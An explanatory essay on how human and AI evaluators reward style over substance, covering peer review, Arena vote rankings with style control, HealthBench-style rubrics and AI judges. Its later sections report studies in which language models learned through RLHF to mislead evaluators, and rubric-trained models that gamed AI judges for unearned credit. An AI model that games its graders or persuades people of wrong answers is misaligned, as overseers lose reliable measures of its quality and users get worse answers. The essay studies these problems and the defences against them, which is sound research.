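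The two figures are compatible because committees reject most papers. Suppose two committees each accept 23 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 23. The second committee then rejected 11 or 12 of the papers that the first accepted, which is about half of the first committee's list. If both had chosen their 23 papers at random, they would disagree on about 35.

A paper in the experiment needed only one favourable committee to be accepted, unless the other found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. This is a sensible way to combine judges who differ in taste, because a reviewer can't block a paper for being dull but can block it for a serious error, even one that everyone else missed. In the planted-error trials, a majority vote on each error would have discarded most of what the reviewers found.

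### Judging soundness alone, or before the results

Some journals don't use an excitement score. PLOS ONE, founded in 2006, asks reviewers whether a study is technically sound and whether its data support its conclusions, but not whether it is important. This removes the reward for novelty and for bold claims about significance, but not the reward for fluent writing. The review then depends entirely on reviewers' ability to find errors, which was poor in the BMJ trials.

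*Registered reports* remove a different signal, the study's results. Authors submit their question and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow it. Reviewers therefore judge the methods before a striking or welcome result can make weak ones look better.

The registered report format seems to have a large effect on what journals publish. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers in their sample reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may also choose the format when they doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat someone else's study, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the review process.

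The same idea could help with grading arguments that show their method. A grader could judge whether it makes sense to count the ill and healthy people who test positive before seeing whether the answer is 9% or 99%. The grader would still have to understand why the method is right.

### Hiding the author

Reviewers may also trust a paper because a famous researcher wrote it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, used to have reviewers score grant applications from 1 to 9 on five criteria, including the investigators and their institution. For applications due on or after 25 January 2025, it combined these two into one factor, expertise and resources, which reviewers no longer score. They say only whether these are sufficient for the project, and explain any gaps. They still score the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility.

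Under the old form, applicants could gain by being more eminent than the project required. Now they should only need to be capable of doing the work. But reviewers still know who is applying, and they still give an overall score based on all three factors. An applicant's reputation can influence that score, or the feasibility score, without any separate record of its effect. A fair test of the reform would need to compare scores for equally good proposals from famous and obscure applicants.

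Many journals and conferences go further and hide the authors' names. This improved reviews in an early trial, but larger studies in 1998 didn't confirm the benefit. In the early trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), each of 127 manuscripts went to two reviewers, one of whom saw no names. The reviews written without names averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality, against 3.1 for the others. In 1998, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found no difference in review quality at the BMJ large enough to matter to an editor. In Godlee's trial, hiding the names didn't help reviewers find the eight planted errors.

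These trials mostly measured how good the reviews were, but the main argument for anonymity is that it makes the verdict fairer. A reviewer can write equally thorough reports on a famous author's paper and a beginner's, and still give the famous author the benefit of the doubt. In Godlee's trial, hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, although the estimate was imprecise and came from reviews of a single paper.

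Anonymity also often fails. Even in the 1990 trial it worked for only 73% of reviewers, and authors now often post papers online before review. According to ACL, reviewers at the 2023 conference identified 49% of the papers that had already appeared online. Such papers got higher scores for both excitement and soundness. Better papers may be more likely to appear early, but scores were also higher when reviewers only thought they had guessed the authors from the text. Other considerations evidently still affect the soundness score when reviewers are told to judge soundness separately.

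### When AI writes the paper

Until recently, a well-written paper was some evidence that its authors knew their subject, because it was hard to write one otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often competent authors produce well-written papers than other authors do. Suppose half of all submissions come from authors who understand their work, and that 80% of those papers are well written, compared with 20% of the rest. A well-written paper then has an 80% chance of coming from authors who understand their work. If AI raises the two rates to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to 95/(95 + 85), or 53%, barely above the 50% for all submissions.

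The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, thinks something similar is happening in its field. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee writes that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. These papers may contain real advances, but the committee worries that their authors couldn't explain the work at the conference or answer basic questions about it.

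For the 2027 conference, the committee therefore requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare slides, but a person has to give the talk. The committee also abolished anonymity, made submissions public and limited each author to five papers. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Despite the five-paper limit, submissions roughly doubled, from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on STOC's public list for 2027.

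The video replaces a signal that AI has made easy to produce with one that is still fairly hard to produce. Reading out an AI-written script is easy, but speaking convincingly about a proof for half an hour without understanding it is probably harder. A live interview would be a better test, because reviewers could interrupt to ask why a step is necessary.

Judging a talk also raises the problems of debate judging. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* say that production quality won't count, but they allow reviewers to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk", whatever the paper's technical merits. A nervous speaker, or one speaking in a second language, may understand a proof perfectly and explain it badly. Reviewers also learn the speaker's name and university, so authors are no longer anonymous. The committee has reasons to accept these problems, because it is choosing conference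 talks as well as papers and wants authors to stand behind their work.

Reviewers can also use AI to polish their writing. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers to a policy that banned AI language models in reviewing. Other papers stayed under a policy that let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer. Senior reviewers overseeing the process rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, or 0.04 points higher after adjusting for length. The papers' own scores barely differed, at 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it.

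A second comparison, between reviews of the same paper, again found slightly longer reviews under the looser policy, but no difference in how senior reviewers rated them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, so the experiment shows the effect of the policies better than the effect of AI itself.

STOC's experiment has no results yet because the committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't show whether a proof is correct, so reviewers still have to check the paper. The instructions also forbid authors from using the video to fix an error or supply a missing step.

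## Public votes on chatbot answers

Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, lets anyone ask a question, read two models' answers and choose the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Voters need no training or knowledge of the subject, and unlike reviewers for journals and conferences, who are given a form to fill in, they get no criteria. This is holistic scoring without a rubric, so the votes show what people reward when nobody tells them what to look for.

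### From votes to a ranking

The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. A voter can choose A or B, call it a tie, or mark both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear straight after the vote, and votes cast after that don't count towards the rankings. Arena's policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is ranked.

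A good reason to let voters use their own standards is that only the person who wrote a question knows what they wanted, as Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search Arena*. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is the best judge of whether they like it. But people usually ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, so they may struggle to check what the chatbot says.

To turn votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that developers also use to fit reward models. Here it gives a strength, *β*, to each AI model instead of a reward to each answer. If *P* is the probability that A beats B, then

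ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*(A) − *β*(B).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win for A.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The gap in strength is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If B beats C by the same margin, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no voter has compared them. The ratings are the strengths that best fit all the votes. They depend only on which model won each vote, so a model that is right more often and a model that writes more impressively can end up with the same rating.

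### Taking style out of the ratings

LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS was the research group behind the site at the time, and it suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. Its remedy, *style control*, adds four terms to the formula:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β*(A) − *β*(B) + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄.

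Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), and the matching *γ* measures how strongly the votes follow that feature. LMSYS divided the difference between the answers by their sum, so that proportions matter more than absolute amounts. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the results to make the four coefficients comparable.

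The calculation can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If model A beats model B more often on questions where A writes more, the formula counts the extra wins as an effect of length and the rest as strength.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). The examples here assume that one unit of *z* is a standard deviation, as is usual after rescaling. If two models are equally strong and one answer is a unit longer, the longer answer should win 56% of the time. A model A that beats model B in 60% of votes leads by 0.405 in log-odds. If A's answers are typically one unit longer, length accounts for 0.249 of that lead and leaves 0.156, so A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. If A's answers were typically two units longer, the remaining lead would be −0.09 and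 B would rank higher.

The table shows how some ranks changed when LMSYS introduced style control. Models can share a rank if the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | Rank on all questions | Rank on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
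| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

All these models are now obsolete, but their changes in rank show how much the correction mattered. Grok-2 mini had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the ranking for all questions. After the correction it was 14 places behind, though the top-ranked model stayed the same.

Length had the largest coefficient, but formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more. When LMSYS corrected only for length, Opus rose from 16th to 14th. When LMSYS corrected only for formatting, Opus rose to 8th, probably because it used plainer layouts than its rivals.

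### When a longer answer is a better one

Style control removes everything that correlates with length, including any merit. LMSYS acknowledged this problem. A worked explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. Most of the plain answer to the medical question is arithmetic. If voters like the answer for its arithmetic, style control attributes part of their approval to a preference for long answers.

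Suppose each extra unit of length brings useful content that raises the log-odds of a win by 0.15, and voters also like length for its own sake, which adds 0.10. The votes show only the total of 0.25, so style control subtracts all of it, although only 0.10 is bias.

More votes of the same kind wouldn't separate the two effects. To do that, researchers would have to change only the length, as Goldberg and colleagues did when they padded peer reviews. Their result shows that reviewers, at least, can prefer a longer text for its length alone.

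There is also some evidence that voters favour longer answers partly for their content. Miroyan and colleagues studied votes on AI models that search the web, and found a length coefficient of 0.334 for all questions but only 0.156 for requests to look up a fact. The difference is consistent with this explanation because extra material is less useful in a factual lookup. But voters still leaned towards longer answers when they had only asked for a fact.

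Another correction shows more clearly how adjusting votes can penalize better answers. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a leaderboard based on votes that people cast during ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that voters tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait looks like careful thought. Scale AI therefore added loading time to its style controls. But the "thinking" versions of some Claude models, which work through a problem before replying, were both slower and better on difficult questions. Correcting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. This probably penalized the model in part for the thinking that had improved its answers, although with all the controls together it fell only to 3rd.

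### Features that nobody measured

Style control also fails to remove voters' bias towards a feature that is missing from its formula, and the ratings count that bias as strength, unless the feature tends to occur with one that is measured. When LMSYS left out length, for example, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

A friendly tone was one of these missing features until April 2025. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had an AI model rate the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, but this raw win rate may partly reflect stronger models being friendlier. Once Chen and colleagues adjusted for model strength and formatting, tone had a much smaller effect than length, and emojis made almost no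 difference. Still, when tone and emojis were added to style control, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral tone, rose.

Adjusting votes for tone can also remove real differences in quality. Very negative replies beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A polite reply would have been a worse answer for those users.

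The experimental Llama model had caused a dispute that same month. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public review and promised to add the version Meta had released to the site.

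Developers can still learn a lot about what voters like. Under Arena's 2026 policy, they may test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously and privately receive the results and data from the conversations. If they release one of the versions, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for a score that was high by luck, but not for a bias that new voters share with earlier ones. A developer who tests ten versions and releases the voters' favourite may be choosing the most knowledgeable version or the most ingratiating one. Choosing the most ingratiating version would be judge hacking, even if the developer didn't intend it.

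### What Arena does now

Voters' tastes seem to have changed little as models improved. The length coefficient was 0.238 in Chen and colleagues' analysis, close to the previous year's 0.249. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time.

Scale AI found the same preference in votes on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Style control moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often wrote long answers, from 1st to 4th. In this study, 89% of the people had a college degree, so general education evidently doesn't remove the preference.

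Arena still uses style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. But the same correction doesn't suit every kind of question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site made ratings without style control the default for its web-search leaderboard, because style affected those votes differently and the operators wanted to study the difference first.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats, and it found two new biases in these votes. Voters tended to prefer the answer on the left. They also favoured a model if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for each bias. The correction for position is safer than the one for length because an answer's position does not affect its quality.

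Arena has also tried to improve the votes themselves. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. This removes arbitrary votes, but not votes from people who share a common bias, because their voting patterns look normal.

In November 2025 it added a leaderboard for the most demanding 5.5% of questions, which it calls "expert". It selects these questions by their depth and specificity, not by testing voters. Someone who can write a detailed legal question probably knows more law than the average voter, but may have asked it because they couldn't answer it themselves.

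For longer tasks, Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out work in many steps. The leaderboard also counts what users do, such as whether they download the finished file or have to correct the agent. Counting these actions doesn't require asking users which answer sounded better, although a satisfied user can still download a spreadsheet with a wrong formula.

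### Citations that don't support the claim

An AI model that searches the web can cite a page for each claim, so voters see its sources as well as its prose. Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,650 votes on such models over seven weeks in 2025 and added the number of citations to the rating formula, where its coefficient was 0.209. If one unit is again a standard deviation, an answer that is one unit ahead on citations and equal in other respects should win about 55% of votes.

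The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims in about 800 conversations. An AI system split each answer into individual claims, read the page cited for each one and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Voters apparently rewarded supporting citations only slightly more than irrelevant ones, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, which could mean that voters overlooked them or that there were too few to measure an effect.

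These results are correlations, and an AI system assigned the labels. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other good qualities. But the two coefficients are nearly equal, which is hard to explain if many voters were opening the links and rewarding citations that supported the answer. The validation study in the polished medical answer would be an irrelevant citation. Rezaei and Lovorn's raters made a related mistake when they gave marks for sources to an essay that had none.

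Voters were somewhat less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia and more likely to choose ones that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media. This preference may be reasonable, because Miroyan and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles cited in rejected answers were often too broad for the question, or out of date when the question was about recent events.

A smaller test suggests that voters can also recognise useful information without seeing citations. Miroyan and colleagues put two versions of the same Gemini model on the ordinary chat leaderboard, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. The two did about equally well over all 544 contests, but voters preferred the version with search on requests to look up a fact, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = .012). The answers with search typically had more precise dates, names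 and figures, which don't prove accuracy but are better evidence of substance than a row of links.

Three experts also judged 100 of the contests to check whether users were voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is reasonable, since the experts couldn't know exactly what each user wanted. The comparison can't show who was right when experts and users disagreed, or whether the experts also liked irrelevant citations.

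### Confidence hides errors

The style and sentiment controls don't include confidence, which is also part of tone. A confident answer may be more dangerous than a cheerful one if it makes people less likely to notice mistakes.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with crowd workers, people recruited online and paid for short tasks. The researchers gave AI models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of workers rated the overall quality of each answer, and another marked which kinds of error it contained. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate how often it really occurred.

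Crowd workers missed some factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They were also worse at noticing when an assertive answer misrepresented information in the question. Cautious answers had fewer factual errors by the researchers' count than answers written without special instructions, but the workers thought they had more. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors workers reported.

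The hidden instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious mode replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the workers' error counts with their own for each type of answer. The researchers' counts weren't fully independent, though, because they had designed the experiment and knew what they expected to find. A better test would keep every claim the same and change only phrases such as "I think" and "effectively conclusive".

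Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (.68). This could mean that confident wording raises the rating, that better answers sound more confident, or both. Hosking and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences (RLHF) makes models more assertive, because Llama 2, which was trained this way, was more assertive than other models that people had rated equally good. This is only weak evidence, because the models differed in many other ways, and all of them are now long out of date.

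In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues looked at whether separate marks solve the problem. Workers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it repeated itself or contained a factual error. Other workers gave overall scores. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score the most, while a factual error lowered it much less. The separate question about facts therefore recorded errors that the overall score mostly hid.

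But the separate marks weren't independent. To check workers' attention, the researchers included some answers that a model had written to a different question. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Answering the wrong question doesn't make an answer less accurate, and the instructions had told workers to judge facts without regard to the question. This halo effect occurred even with simple yes-or-no questions.

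Wu and Aji (2023) had raised a similar concern about rankings based on people's preferences in *Style Over Substance*. They created answers with deliberate flaws and compared how crowd workers, experts and AI judges rated them. They called the way these judges treated factual errors a "concerning bias". *Style Outweighs Substance* reports related problems in newer AI judges.

### Training a model on approval

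*Search Arena* measures what people like in answers that already exist, but a model in training can change its answers until people like them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studies models on questions that have a correct answer and on programming tasks. Models trained on the usual, imperfect kind of reward learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answer was wrong.

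The researchers then tested a perfect reward. They rewarded the model only for correct answers in the question-answering task, and only for programs that passed every test in the programming task. Correctness increased, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell.

The explanations were part of the reason. In the question-answering task, the reward depended only on the final answer, not on how well the model explained it. Evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". Rewarding correct results therefore avoids much of the pressure to persuade, but it makes it harder for people to decide whether to trust a particular answer. A model trained this way could also become more accurate and gain little or nothing on a leaderboard based on votes.

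## Question-specific checklists for AI answers

A program can't check advice to a patient the way it can check a sum, but an expert can list in advance what a good reply to that patient should contain, and a less expert judge can then look for those points. Such a list is called an *itemised rubric*. It resembles the checklist that helped beginners catch missing details in clinical trial reports, except that the expert writes a new list for each question.

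The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models on medical conversations. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation, and 262 physicians from 60 countries developed them.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Every criterion carries points, some of them negative, and the score is

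(points for all the criteria met) / (total of the positive points available).

Inspect Evals' public version of *HealthBench* sends the judge each criterion separately. A single reply can score below zero, but the average over all conversations has a minimum of zero.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for grading answers to a real question from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone and who wants better posture.

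| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture | +9 |
| Suggests less texting and more calls | +6 |
| Fails to advise getting professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or numbness develops | −5 |

Suppose the list had only these three items. A reply with good instructions and the warning, but nothing about texting, would score 9/15, or 60%. The same reply without the warning would score (9 − 5)/15, or 27%. A warm and beautifully written reply that only sympathised would score −5/15, or −33%.

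### Why a specific criterion leaves less room for style

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. One criterion requires the reply to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A judge without medical training can look for that figure and notice if it is missing, even when the reply sounds confident. If the criterion were "is accurate and clear", a judge who didn't know the treatment would probably go by how the reply sounded.

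"States the correct dose" falls between the two. It directs the judge to one fact and excludes wording and layout, but a judge who doesn't know the dose still has to guess. The protection is much stronger when the expert who writes the criterion includes the figure, because the judge then only has to compare. For the medical test, a judge who couldn't do the calculation could still reject the polished answer using the criterion "gives the probability as about 9%".

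Some HealthBench criteria are this specific. In an example from *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a physician asks about new guidance on cardiac arrest, and the reply must note that vasopressin is no longer a recommended substitute for epinephrine. *PanCanBench* (2026), a similar test about pancreatic cancer, uses full-sentence criteria and avoids partial credit. *ExecRubrics* (2026), citing older research on education, notes that raters can interpret vaguer criteria differently from one another or fall back on an overall impression.

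### Agreement with physicians

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met some of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, usually two for each pairing of reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1, the original AI judge, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% for both.

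GPT-4.1's *macro F1* score was 0.709. This measure weights "met" and "not met" equally, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the more common verdict. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. A judge that always chose "met" would match 77% of their verdicts, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

These figures cover only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations, on topics such as emergency referrals and when to ask for more information. They don't measure how well an AI judge handles a criterion about vasopressin, which may be easier because it is a matter of fact. Physicians disagreed more about criteria with evaluative wording, but a statistical model that included wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Better wording of the criteria would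 therefore reduce disagreement a little, and questions with more complete and less ambiguous information might reduce it more.

### Omissions and mistakes in the list

A judge who follows the list ignores anything that isn't on it. If a reply to the person with neck pain met both positive criteria, included the warning and also recommended a harmful exercise, it would still score 100% on the three criteria above. The author would have to anticipate harmful exercises to add a negative criterion for them.

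The author may also include a point that matters little. A reply that teaches someone to hold the phone at eye level is almost as useful to them if it doesn't mention calls, but it loses 6 of the 15 points for the omission.

A mistake in a checklist can reward bluffing. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word doesn't exist and is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The AI model that wrote the checklist didn't flag the word, and assigned 4 of the 24 positive points to explaining what immulcifiers do. A reply that confidently invents an explanation can therefore earn points that a reply correctly saying there is no such thing may lose. Adding judges wouldn't help, since they would all use the same checklist.

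Checklists also tend to reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to mention a listed point. Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored only 13%, according to Inspect Evals, probably because they wrote briefly and left out points that a chatbot would include, not because they knew so little medicine.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a correction for length. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to measure how scores rise with length. It now deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 3,000-character reply loses about 6 points. Shorter replies gain points at the same rate. This method improves on Arena's style control by comparing models with wordier versions of themselves instead of with rivals. But like style control, it removes the credit for any useful advice in the extra text.

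### From checklists to training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used itemised rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. Their method has four steps.

1. An AI model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An AI judge scores each answer with the help of the list.
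4. A training algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

In one version, the judge ticks the criteria the answer meets and a formula adds up their weights. In another, the judge reads the whole list and gives one score from 1 to 10. The single score worked slightly better overall, though it is a form of holistic scoring and leaves less of a record.

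The table shows how models scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. The judge always gave a single score from 1 to 10, and only the help it received differed.

| Help for the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written list, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written list, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
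| HealthBench's own list | 34.8% |

Giving the judge only a reference answer produced 7.8 of the 12 points between the worst and best results, so much of the benefit may come from giving the judge expert information in any form. But using a list isn't enough by itself. The model did worse when Gunjal and colleagues replaced the question-specific lists with the same generic criteria for every question, such as whether the answer was concise and contained correct information.

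GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would have scored well on the test too. This can't explain the whole benefit, because models trained with checklists also did somewhat better on multiple-choice science questions.

### Meeting the criteria without improving

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of judge hacking in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models then checked which criteria the answers actually met.

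When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the mistaken credits, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. A rubric's author can prevent this by splitting the criterion. In other cases, the judge gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or because the answer was on the right topic.

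A better judge couldn't fix flaws in the checklists. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models also compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklists, but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their ratings without the checklists, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what training had changed.

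| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these lists was for including something in the answer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The lists physicians wrote for HealthBench are more balanced, but 76% of their weight is still for content that is present.

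No human readers compared the answers, so the evidence that they got worse comes from AI judges. But AI judges usually favour longer answers, which makes their preference for the original model more convincing. The researchers also ran each experiment only once and didn't test whether more balanced lists would have prevented the decline.

Longer replies may also account for some of the HealthBench gain of a more recent model, KMed-31B, a medical model from November 2026. It learned partly from itemised rubrics, and every criterion in the last rubric stage had a positive weight. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), training raised the score of the version that reasons before answering from 24 to 51 on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores aren't adjusted for length. The model's scores on four multiple-choice medical tests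 barely changed.

### Hidden criteria, penalties and gates

One defence is to make the list harder to learn. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They hid the same criteria for every answer to a question, so the answers remained comparable. GPT-4o-mini again judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored the model on a different set of questions.

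In the main science experiment, the training judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Hiding half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points and raised the average over the last 200 steps from 50.4 to 57.4. The gain on medical questions was only about 2 points. The science scores peaked between 67 and 70 in every version, so stopping training at the peak would have worked better than hiding criteria and continuing.

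Finding the peak normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper measure. They showed the model the checklist and had it write answers, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the checklist. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the checklist rewards. In all four main experiments, it peaked within 100 training steps of the point where the three leading models rated the answers highest.

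Penalties are an obvious remedy for lists that mostly reward additions, but they did not help in the one direct test. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalty items, or "pitfalls", from their AI-written lists, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that AI authors are poor at predicting which mistakes a model will make. Penalties might work better if physicians wrote them or if they were based on errors the model had already made. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise and reweight criteria during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the list before training starts.

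A gate would prevent a reply from making up for a dangerous dose with points elsewhere. Two medical benchmarks described in *InclusionMed* (2026) work this way. PhysicianBench passes a case only if every checkpoint passes, and CHI-Bench requires success on both the workflow and the rubric. But both benchmarks test finished models. Gunjal, Mahmoud, Yang and their colleagues didn't train a model with a gate, so we can't tell from their results whether a gate would reduce gaming.

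Developers can also combine checklists with other kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that rewarded correct results on questions with a definite answer and used rubrics only for open-ended ones. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone.

### When AI judges apply broader criteria

Many AI judges still work with broad criteria, and in 2024 they were strongly biased towards style. *Style Outweighs Substance* had judges compare answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and give an overall verdict. Across the models they judged, the average correlation with the overall score was .999 for style, .881 for correctness and .114 for conciseness.

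A model that writes well may also be right more often, so the researchers also altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers without deliberately changing any facts lowered it by 63%, and using a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A single wrong fact may leave much of an answer intact, but in medicine it can be the fact that matters. As with the human raters in earlier sections, separate criteria did not stop style from influencing the overall verdict.

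Those judges are now obsolete, and stronger ones favour padded answers less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless filler to answers. Their measure of bias towards the padded versions fell from 0.547 for the weakest judge, a small Qwen3 model, to roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But even the latest MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

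### Why more AI judges add little

To find out how much a majority vote of AI judges would help, the same researchers took repeated votes from each model and measured the correlation between its errors. The correlation was at least .94 for the Qwen3 models and about .7 for MiniMax.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their scores reduces error as much as averaging the scores of

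*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of .7, five votes are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/.7, or 1.4. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

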